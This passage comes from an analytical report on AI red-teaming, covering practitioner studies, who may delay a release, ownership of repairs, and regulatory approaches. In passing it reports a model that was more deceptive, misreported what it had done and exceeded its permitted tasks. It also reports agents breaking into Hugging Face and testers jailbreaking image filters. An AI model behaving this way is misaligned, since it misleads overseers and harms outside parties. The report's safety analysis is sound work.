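The researchers use "mediocracy" to mean doing only as much as regulators require. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company didn't intend to be the least compliant in AI safety, but would aim to be the second least. She explained that regulators were unlikely to single it out and that the safest company would give its customers a worse experience.

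This attitude can also restrict what testers look for. A risk-management expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of about four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. His task was to write prompts that might make the chatbot repeat one. On a social media company's team, four people each monitored a different set of keywords and discussed only those.

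A list of five thousand forbidden terms would be useless for finding a wrong dose in a medical chatbot's answers, because an instruction such as "Give her two tablets" contains none of them. The list also makes it easy for managers to report that the team has finished, because somebody can tick off every term.

One company in the study, which was developing a psychological therapy chatbot, did more than the minimum. It arranged for a human counsellor to support test users who showed signs of distress.

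Inertia leads testers to look in the same places as everyone else. A university researcher said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs that follow from the training, and become less creative. The risk-management expert's manager, by contrast, told the team to use its imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed those. That is risky because updates can bring old weaknesses back.

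Teams that rely on experts instead of users can also miss problems that users would have. The therapy company invited psychologists to advise on its chatbot, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent them standard psychological questionnaires, and the company had to shorten the questionnaires. Similarly, a doctor testing the medical chatbot would recognise a wrong dose, but might not realise that a frightened parent would stop reading before the warning at the end.

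Few participants had used research on users to decide which harms to test for. When interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers or people who easily believe others. One contracting firm did recruit particularly aggressive users to join its attacks. Such users help a team imitate attackers, but the team doesn't learn much about victims from them.

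Automated tools might strengthen an outnumbered team. Of the 15 participants, 11 had high hopes for them but didn't rely on them, complaining that they were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't fit their needs. However, the contractor whose boss wanted the blue team to win found that ChatGPT could turn one piece of misinformation into many convincing versions. His colleagues adopted the method, and the red team began to lead the exercises. Automated attackers have since improved, so testers may now trust them more.

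### Where an American study agrees

Singh and colleagues, from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a non-profit, studied a wider range of people. Their 26 interviewees include 11 with a background in industry, as well as academics, government experts, contractors and students. The researchers also observed the 2023 DEF CON event, a test of election misinformation with invited experts, and a community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma. They too found participants through personal networks, so neither study has a representative sample.

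| | *Organization Matters* | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | China | Mainly the United States |
| Evidence | 17 interviews | 26 interviews and three public events |
| Participants | Mostly testers in companies and universities | Developers' staff, outside experts, contractors and members of the public |
| View of late testing | Makes serious findings expensive and unwelcome | Most practitioners think it works best |
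| Main complaint about follow-up | Leaders resist findings | Contractors rarely learn what developers did with them |

The clearest disagreement is about timing. Most practitioners who spoke to Singh and colleagues wanted red-teaming before release but after other assessments, when the product's purpose is clear. An employee at one developer said her team red-teamed only major releases, because testing every small change would be expensive and slow down experiments. An expert in auditing algorithms objected that a test just before launch misses how people really use a product, and wanted a second evaluation after release.

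The two groups may have had different kinds of company in mind. If a company has already run several other checks, it makes sense for the red team to go last and look for what those checks missed. But testing late leaves the company little time to act if the red team is the only serious check, which is one reason to start earlier.

Both studies also suggest that large repairs are hard to get. An auditor told Singh and colleagues that findings might lead a developer to adjust a model through further training, but wouldn't justify retraining it from scratch, which costs millions of dollars. Cost alone may lead a company to reject a repair.

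The studies' findings on familiarity are also consistent. Singh and colleagues conclude that testers who know too little about a system don't know where to look, while those who know it too well become complacent and concentrate on known failures. One of their interviewees also noticed that testers given a list of possible harms tend to rely on it even when they are free to look elsewhere, a problem that was extreme with the Chinese keyword lists.

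Confidentiality agreements can also keep findings from reaching the developer. Some contractors in the American study had chosen not to tell a company about a safety issue because they wanted to write or speak about it publicly later, and feared that doing so after reporting it would break their agreement.

### Whom the red team reports to

A red team could report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch, such as a head of safety. That might have helped the contractors who felt pressure to let the blue team win. But neither study compares teams with different reporting lines, so this is still advice rather than a tested finding. Microsoft separates its red team from its product teams, but that example alone doesn't show whether the separation helps.

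*Organization Matters* calls for support from leaders and clear principles for balancing ethics against business. This is reasonable, but leaders caused the trouble in the weather project. Moving the red team to another department wouldn't help if the heads of both departments wanted the same launch.

Singh and colleagues argue that red-teamers need both independence of mind and an understanding of the organisation. A team that reports to someone far from the engineers may miss informal warnings about which parts of a system are fragile. To avoid this, the red team could work beside the engineers while someone outside the product group decides its budget, promotions and scope.

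### Who can delay a release

A product director may have good personal reasons to reject a delay that would benefit the company. Suppose postponing a medical chatbot for a month costs $200,000 and removes a 5% chance of harm that would cost the company $10 million. The delay avoids an average loss of $500,000, for an average net gain of $300,000. But if the director's bonus depends only on launching on time, she loses it by agreeing to wait. The decision should be made by someone who has to answer for both the cost of delay and the cost of harm.

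An outside rule can also make a finding harder to dismiss. At the fashion company, early test results fell short of what Apple's App Store required for release. This put the team under pressure, but a product director can't overrule Apple as easily as they can overrule a colleague.

The most prominent recent case of test results stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

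Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which relays this from the Wall Street Journal, describes the decision to scrap the launch as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. By contrast, none of the six exercises in the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues led a developer to withhold its model.

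So safety findings can stop a release at a leading developer. The case is weaker evidence about red teams, because the press accounts refer to internal tests without attributing them to a red team or identifying who made the final decision. The accounts therefore offer little guidance on who should have authority to delay a launch.

OpenAI's situation was also unusual. It had been under scrutiny since its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and it had other products to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the company had added two models to its GPT-6 range the week before and expected to release more soon. A start-up with one product and six months of money left would find it much harder to scrap a release.

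The power to delay a release is also not enough if a dangerous test is already running. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's on-call staff responded to an alarm by letting the evaluation continue. A company needs to decide in advance which findings will stop a test or a launch, and who can give that order at any hour.

### Who makes the repair, and who checks it

Several people may be able to fix a problem that a red team finds. If a medical chatbot gives a wrong dose, one engineer could change its training, another could add a filter, and a product manager could make the chatbot ask for the patient's age. Each might assume another is dealing with the problem.

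The interviews provide good evidence that unclear follow-up is a problem. An expert who had joined a red-team exercise told Singh and colleagues that he didn't know whether the developer had changed its filters or content policy as a result. A security practitioner thought red-teaming was partly a waste of time when developers had no process for acting on the results. Giving each finding a named owner is a plausible remedy, but neither study measured whether it leads to more fixes.

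The owner of a flaw also needs enough power to fix it. A developer's employee pointed out that the people who know how to reduce a model's harms often work far from the product, while those who control its use may lack that knowledge. She could change a model's training data but couldn't control how a customer later adapted or used the model. In the weather project, assigning the flaw to a blue-team engineer would have achieved little, because the blue team couldn't change the architecture.

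A single striking answer may also not persuade a company to act. Another interviewee explained that colleagues first look for similar failures and measure how common they are, and that the company's priorities determine which problems they measure first. Naming an owner for each finding before this stage would make someone responsible for it while it waits. A company could test this by assigning owners to a random half of its less serious findings and comparing how many it had fixed in each half after three months.

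Retesting after a repair has better support, because repairs can fail or cause new problems. Some developers tried to make image generators less stereotyped by adding words such as "female" or "Black" to users' requests for pictures of doctors. Singh and colleagues link this technique to the controversy over Google Gemini's pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. UK AISI's rounds of attack and repair with OpenAI are a more encouraging example. Neither case had a comparison group, but both involved real systems.

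A retest should also check how the repair affects responses to harmless requests. Suppose the medical chatbot gives 12 wrong doses in 200 test questions. After the repair it gives none, but it refuses to answer 80 of the questions. A team that counted only wrong doses would report complete success, even though many parents would have to look for the dose somewhere less reliable.

The tester who found the flaw can repeat the original attack, and someone who hasn't seen the repair can try variations. These checks, plus a set of harmless questions, might take an afternoon, so a company that can afford a full exercise only for major releases could still run them after every serious repair.

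## How detailed should red-teaming rules be?

A company can assign an owner to every finding and retest every repair, and still red-team its medical chatbot badly. A regulator that wants better testing could issue high-level guidance that states what an exercise should achieve and lets the team choose the method, or a prescriptive procedure that specifies the steps, tests, staffing or tools.

Most of the evidence on this choice is expert opinion, legal argument and the text of the rules. No published study seems to have compared companies that red-team under loose rules with similar companies under strict ones.

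### The case for fixed procedures

Suppose two companies sell medical chatbots. One red team gets dangerous advice in 40 of 500 attempts, and the other in 20 of 500. If each team wrote its own questions, the second chatbot could be safer, or the second team could be worse at its job. If both teams asked the same 500 questions and scored the answers the same way, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time between two equally safe chatbots. A hospital could use that result to choose a product.

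Red-teaming exercises are hard to compare even within one organisation because teams tailor their attacks, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Teams also score answers differently. The safety company ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates refusals from nonsensical answers, since nonsense may mean that the model failed to recognise a dangerous request. If a model gives 10 harmful answers, 30 nonsensical ones and 60 refusals, one company could call it 90% safe and another 60%, depending on whether they count nonsense as safe.

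CSET (2025) argues for more standardisation, drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024 for people from universities, government and industry. The participants acknowledged that red-teaming had no established best practices. CSET suggests that a test of a model's safeguards should perhaps always include a version without them. A team that tests only the guarded model might find five harmful answers without knowing how many the safeguards prevented. If the unguarded model gives 60, the safeguards prevent most of them, but if it gives only six, they make little difference.

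Fixed procedures can also set a minimum amount of testing. Testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3, and no rule entitled them to more time. A required testing period would have forced the company to wait or to break the rule openly. Rules matter most for companies that intend to do as little as possible, like the Chinese e-commerce firm that aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because such companies would do more if regulators required it.

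Third, a standard form makes gaps visible. If the form has a field for who tested the chatbot in Vietnamese, the company has to name someone or leave the space blank. Without a form, the company can say "we red-teamed the product" and mention only the languages it covered. Feffer and colleagues found that developers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises in their 2024 survey. Developers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts. The researchers warn that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

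### The case against them

Detailed rules work badly when nobody knows the best method yet. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe testing advanced AI as more art than science, and warn that overly specific requirements may soon be obsolete. Some developers told Ofcom they feared a prescriptive standard would "lock in" one approach while the field was still young.

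Companies may also learn to pass the test. Schuett and colleagues use Volkswagen as an example of how companies game rules. It fitted cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. An AI developer could do something similar without meaning to cheat. Suppose the medical chatbot has 100 kinds of failure and the official test covers 20. If engineers fix those 20, the chatbot gets a perfect score but still has the other 80.

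Fixed procedures can also narrow what testers look for, as the keyword lists did for some testers in China. Some harms don't fit a common procedure. Ofcom notes that making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so a rule requiring every company to test directly whether its model could produce such material would make them risk prosecution.

Detailed rules can also be expensive to follow. Ofcom estimated that a fictional social media company would need 12 people, working a total of 143 days, to test a new chatbot for content about eating disorders. Only 33 of those days are for the specialist in eating disorders, who helps to plan the tests and analyse the results but does not run them. If a rule required a separate exercise of this size for each of ten kinds of harm, the total would be 1,430 days, or about six and a half years of one person's work. Ofcom expects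 later exercises to be cheaper, but a small company might still decide not to offer a chatbot.

A different objection is that a law shouldn't single out red-teaming. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop that RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, held in September 2023 to inform the UK government. The workshop's main conclusions were that red-teaming suits known and medium-term risks but is of limited use for finding unknown or chronic ones, and that any mandate should focus on a company's whole approach to managing risk.

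This objection is strongest for harms that build up slowly, such as patients' growing reliance on a chatbot. If the law named only red-teaming, a hospital might pay for it and cut the budget for monitoring real conversations.

The two workshops' conclusions are compatible. A standards body can publish a common way to red-team without any law making companies use it, and a law can require companies to manage risk while leaving them to decide where red-teaming fits. Participants at both workshops agreed that the field needed clearer shared practice. Both were discussions among invited experts, and neither tested whether standardised exercises find more problems.

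### When should a regulator write a rule?

Schuett and colleagues use the example of a motorway to explain the difference between rules and principles. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Drivers know in advance whether they are obeying the limit, and the police can check with a camera. To decide whether someone drove at a reasonable speed, a court has to consider the road, the weather and the traffic.

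One proposal is that a regulator write a specific rule only if it understands the risk and knows which behaviour would reduce it. Specific rules can also be preferable when companies need legal certainty before they invest, or have reasons to interpret a principle in their own favour. The regulator also has to decide who fills in the details, and should choose someone who has the expertise, can update the text quickly and doesn't profit from weak requirements.

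By these criteria, Schuett and colleagues conclude that red-teaming requirements should stay abstract for now, even in voluntary standards. Their main reason is that testers need to draw out everything a model can do. The most effective techniques differ between models, and the developer's staff usually know them best. A somewhat more specific law could name the dangerous abilities to test for, involve independent third parties and require developers to consider the results before release.

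For reporting, by contrast, Schuett and colleagues recommend quite specific rules on what developers must disclose, because regulators already have a fairly clear idea of the information they need and companies have commercial reasons to keep it private.

Enforcement is the weak point. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, which by their own tests calls for specific rules or close supervision. They choose supervision: regulators would have powers to investigate and correct a developer, and some regulators might work permanently in its offices. This only works if the regulator has staff who can recognise a poor red-teaming exercise. Otherwise, the company decides for itself what "test the model adequately" means.

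Governments have gained some of that expertise since 2024, as UK AISI's tests have shown. But UK AISI tests by agreement with developers, so if it finds a red-team exercise inadequate, it has no power to order a better one.

Schuett and colleagues expect requirements to become more specific as good practice emerges, but US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. Regulators started with detailed rules and began moving towards principles in the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. The comparison is imperfect because those regulators began with more expertise than the industry, whereas AI developers know more than their regulators.

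### From goals to steps

Red-teaming rules can be binding but vague, or detailed but voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding but gives little detail on how to red-team. It applies stricter duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine them in August 2026. According to IAPP's *Emerging trends in regulating generative AI*, they must also describe their testing measures in detail. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) criticises the Act for not specifying minimum conditions for outside scrutiny.

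A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills some of these gaps. Developers that sign it promise to use evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and to give those teams enough time, computing power and access to the model. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, except in some cases, such as when they search and can't find anyone qualified. The Code defines what triggers a new assessment but leaves the choice of attacks to the team. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and explain how.

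In the United States, NIST offers voluntary guidance. The think tank IAPS (2024) had asked it to cover threat modelling and the realistic simulation of persistent, well-resourced attackers. In July 2024, NIST published a generative-AI profile, a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, which sorts risks into 12 categories and suggests actions for each. According to the profile, the quality of red-teaming depends on the team's background and expertise. It describes exercises with experts, the public or both, but sets no minimum number of testers or hours. A year later, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the underlying framework. A company that bases its list of harms on official guidance could therefore see that list change for political reasons.

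Ofcom's paper isn't formal guidance either, although the regulator said in 2024 that it might later recommend red-teaming in its codes. The ten good practices it suggests include defining the harm with examples, deciding in advance what success rate would make a model unsafe, retesting after every major change, and keeping open the option of cancelling a release. Ofcom doesn't say what the unsafe rate should be, so a company could set a threshold it knows the model will pass.

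Japan's AI Safety Institute gives more procedural detail. Its guide, first published in September 2024, divides an exercise into 15 steps, from assembling the team to checking on fixes afterwards. A company following the guide still chooses which risks to test for and which attacks to try.

An international specification is on the way. ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish technical standards, registered a red-teaming project in April 2025. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is to cover definitions, planning, execution and reporting for all types of AI system. In August 2026, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, still listed it as an approved work item. Other parts of the series are at different stages:

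- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives requirements and guidance for testing AI systems in general, and is already in force as a published document.
- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is a draft on systems that generate text. It builds on the red-teaming part, which isn't finished.

According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires security testing before an AI system's release and expects operators to test the system again before they deploy it. The standard also encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells such testing, so it would benefit from this recommendation.

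The table is ordered roughly from rules that set goals to rules that specify steps. The last row adds the EU's much more prescriptive rules for testing the computer security of banks and other financial institutions.

| Instrument | Force | Staffing | Timing | Method | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Left open | Left open | Adversarial testing of any suitable kind | Documentation for regulators |
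| NIST's profile | Voluntary | Suggests diverse teams with domain expertise | Mainly before release | Suggested actions to choose from | Suggests further analysis before managers use the results |
| Ofcom's paper | Voluntary | Technical and subject knowledge | Repeated after major changes | Defined harms and success thresholds | Published as widely as possible |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, helps show compliance with the Act | Qualified teams, usually with outside evaluators | Trigger points | High standard of rigour, attacks left open | Reports to the EU's AI Office |
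| Japan's guide | Voluntary | Attack specialists and domain experts | Before release and afterwards | 15 steps | Final report and follow-up |
| EU finance rules | Binding for selected institutions | Minimum years of experience | At least every three years | Realistic attacks on live systems | Reports, repair plan and official attestation |

### What banks have to do

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. Under the Act, financial institutions that regulators select must undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which specialists imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack them. Tests must usually take place at least every three years, though a regulator can change the interval.

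Detailed rules from 2025 require an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references from earlier assignments. A separate provider studies who might attack the institution and how. The active attack then lasts at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the institution reports its findings and plans repairs, and the authority attests that the test met the requirements.

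The European Central Bank published a voluntary framework for such tests in 2018, so banks, testers and regulators had several years of practice before the law made the details binding. Schuett and colleagues recommend the same order for AI.

Several of the finance rules would work poorly for AI, most clearly the experience requirement. ChatGPT is about four years old, so nobody outside OpenAI can have five years' experience of attacking it. If a regulator counted years in computer security instead, the medical chatbot would get the team of English-speaking engineers from the earlier example, and a paediatrician who could recognise a wrong dose at once would not qualify to test it.

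Success is also easier to recognise when testing a bank, which can check a log to see whether the testers reached its payment system. If a chatbot tells a parent to give a feverish child two tablets, someone has to know the child's weight, the strength of the tablets and the correct dose before calling the answer a failure.

Studying likely attackers doesn't help much with that parent either, because the parent isn't an attacker. And a company might replace the model behind its chatbot several times in three years, which would leave most versions untested.

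The minimum duration is more promising. Twelve weeks before every release would be too long for a small update, but guaranteeing a smaller number of hours for each serious risk would keep a launch date from cutting testing short. The repair plan is also more promising, since contractors in the American interviews often never learned what developers had done with their findings. Neither requirement limits which attacks the red team can try.

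### A trial of official guidance

In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence held a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Participants used NIST's generative-AI profile to assess several AI systems. Wired reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and that NIST had never published the resulting report. Participants also said that some of the profile's risk categories were too poorly defined to be useful.

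The 139 findings can't show that the profile helped, because no similar group attacked the same systems without it. The complaint about definitions is better evidence, since it comes from people who had tried to apply them. More prescriptive steps wouldn't solve the problem with definitions, because testers who disagree about what counts as a privacy violation will still disagree after following the same 15 steps.

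Precise definitions therefore seem a good place to start standardising. They make results easier to compare without limiting how testers attack. They could still discourage testers from reporting a harm that fits no category, so a standard form should include space for unclassified findings. Feffer and colleagues' later experiment with automated attackers suggests that precise definitions might also reduce the number of successful attacks.

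### Fixing the questions

Feffer and colleagues offer a compromise between a goal and a procedure. Their question bank lists what an organisation should be able to explain about its red-teaming, but doesn't prescribe how to do it.

| When | What the organisation should be able to answer |
|---|---|
| Before | Which version will the team test, and with which safeguards? What is the threat model? Why did this weakness take priority over others? How much risk is acceptable? |
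| During | Who is on the team, and what blind spots might it have? How much time, computing power and access do testers get? Do these match a real adversary's? What instructions and automated tools do they use? |
| After | Who can read the report, and why are some details missing? What did the exercise cost? Who will make the repairs, and how will anyone know whether they worked? |

Answering these questions would quickly expose the weaknesses of the engineers' exercise on the medical chatbot. The engineers would have to write, under blind spots, that nobody on the team spoke Spanish or Vietnamese or had medical training. The company could go ahead anyway, but its managers could no longer claim they hadn't known about these gaps.

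A company could still answer the questions too vaguely to be useful, for example by giving its threat model as "misuse" and its acceptable risk as "low". Feffer and colleagues present the question bank as something to improve through further design work and evaluation, and their survey doesn't test whether teams that use it find more failures. An organiser could evaluate the questions by giving them to a random half of its teams and having outside experts compare the two groups' plans before anyone starts testing.

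### Fixing the report

A regulator could require companies to disclose their answers to some of the questions but let them choose their own methods. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend. It also partly answers the "security theater" objection, because a company could no longer describe an afternoon of testing by two interns in the same words as a six-month exercise with doctors.

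The form would need to include amounts. "Medical experts took part" could mean one doctor for one hour, so a better entry would record that a paediatrician and a pharmacist spent 40 hours between them and read 600 answers. It should also record the version tested, which safeguards were active, the number of attempts and what counted as a success. With those facts, an outsider can at least tell when two results aren't comparable.

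Some details have to stay private, because a working jailbreak or a correct answer about a biological weapon would help attackers. Feffer and colleagues accept that organisations may withhold or delay such material if they justify it. The regulator could receive the full report and the public a shorter one. The public version should say what kind of material is missing, as METR's report on four developers did.

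Even an honest red-teaming report can mislead readers who treat it as proof of safety. CSET stresses that red-teaming results are a snapshot of what happened under particular conditions. Requiring companies to publish results could make this misunderstanding more common, because buyers would have more numbers to quote. Listing the untested languages and risks beside the success rate would reduce the danger.

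### A standard core with room to explore

A team can also split its time between standard tests and open exploration. With 300 hours for the medical chatbot, it might spend 60 on a standard set of dose questions and attacks, and 240 on whatever its members think is worth pursuing. The hospital could compare the standard results with those from other chatbots or earlier versions. The exploration could uncover cases missing from the standard set, such as the shared phone or the Vietnamese slang for a fever.

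The company should report the two parts separately. If the failure rate is 2% in the standard part and 30% in the free part, their average means nothing, since testers in the free part were looking for weak points.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave outside hackers about 100 descriptions of prohibited images and paid them for getting its image tools to produce one. The hackers were largely free to choose their methods. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's safety team as saying that many of them knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. A rule that prescribed the attacks would have wasted those abilities. However, the hackers had little reason to report a harm that wasn't among the descriptions.

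Free exploration is the easiest part of red-teaming to cut when a launch is close because, unlike the standard questions, it has no clear end point. It therefore needs protection, and a rule could set a minimum number of hours for it without saying how testers should use them.

The standard part needs regular replacement because developers will eventually train on it. An independent body could keep some of the questions secret, retire old ones and add new ones based on failures that red teams found while exploring. But a company that fails on secret questions can't challenge a mistaken answer key itself, so it would need to appeal to someone who can see the questions.

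### Rules that expire

Regulators can limit the damage from outdated rules by setting review dates. A requirement to use certain attacks might lapse after 18 months unless the regulator renews it, while a requirement to report the number of testers could last much longer. Schuett and colleagues point out that legislation usually takes longest to change and that voluntary standards can also be slow, especially if many parties have to agree. The details most likely to go out of date therefore belong in the document that is quickest to revise.

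Expiry dates have drawbacks. A company may put off buying tools for a rule that could disappear, and every review gives developers another chance to lobby for a weaker rule. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping the old rule in force until it publishes a replacement, though it might then never write one.

Relying only on a fixed review date can also be too slow. The specification that ISO and IEC registered in April 2025 was still unpublished in February 2026, when UK AISI introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, and in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A review 18 months after registration would have come in October 2026, in time to add a requirement to test models during training but too late to prevent the breach. A regulator that also reviewed its rules after a serious incident or a new class of attack could have started a review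 in February.
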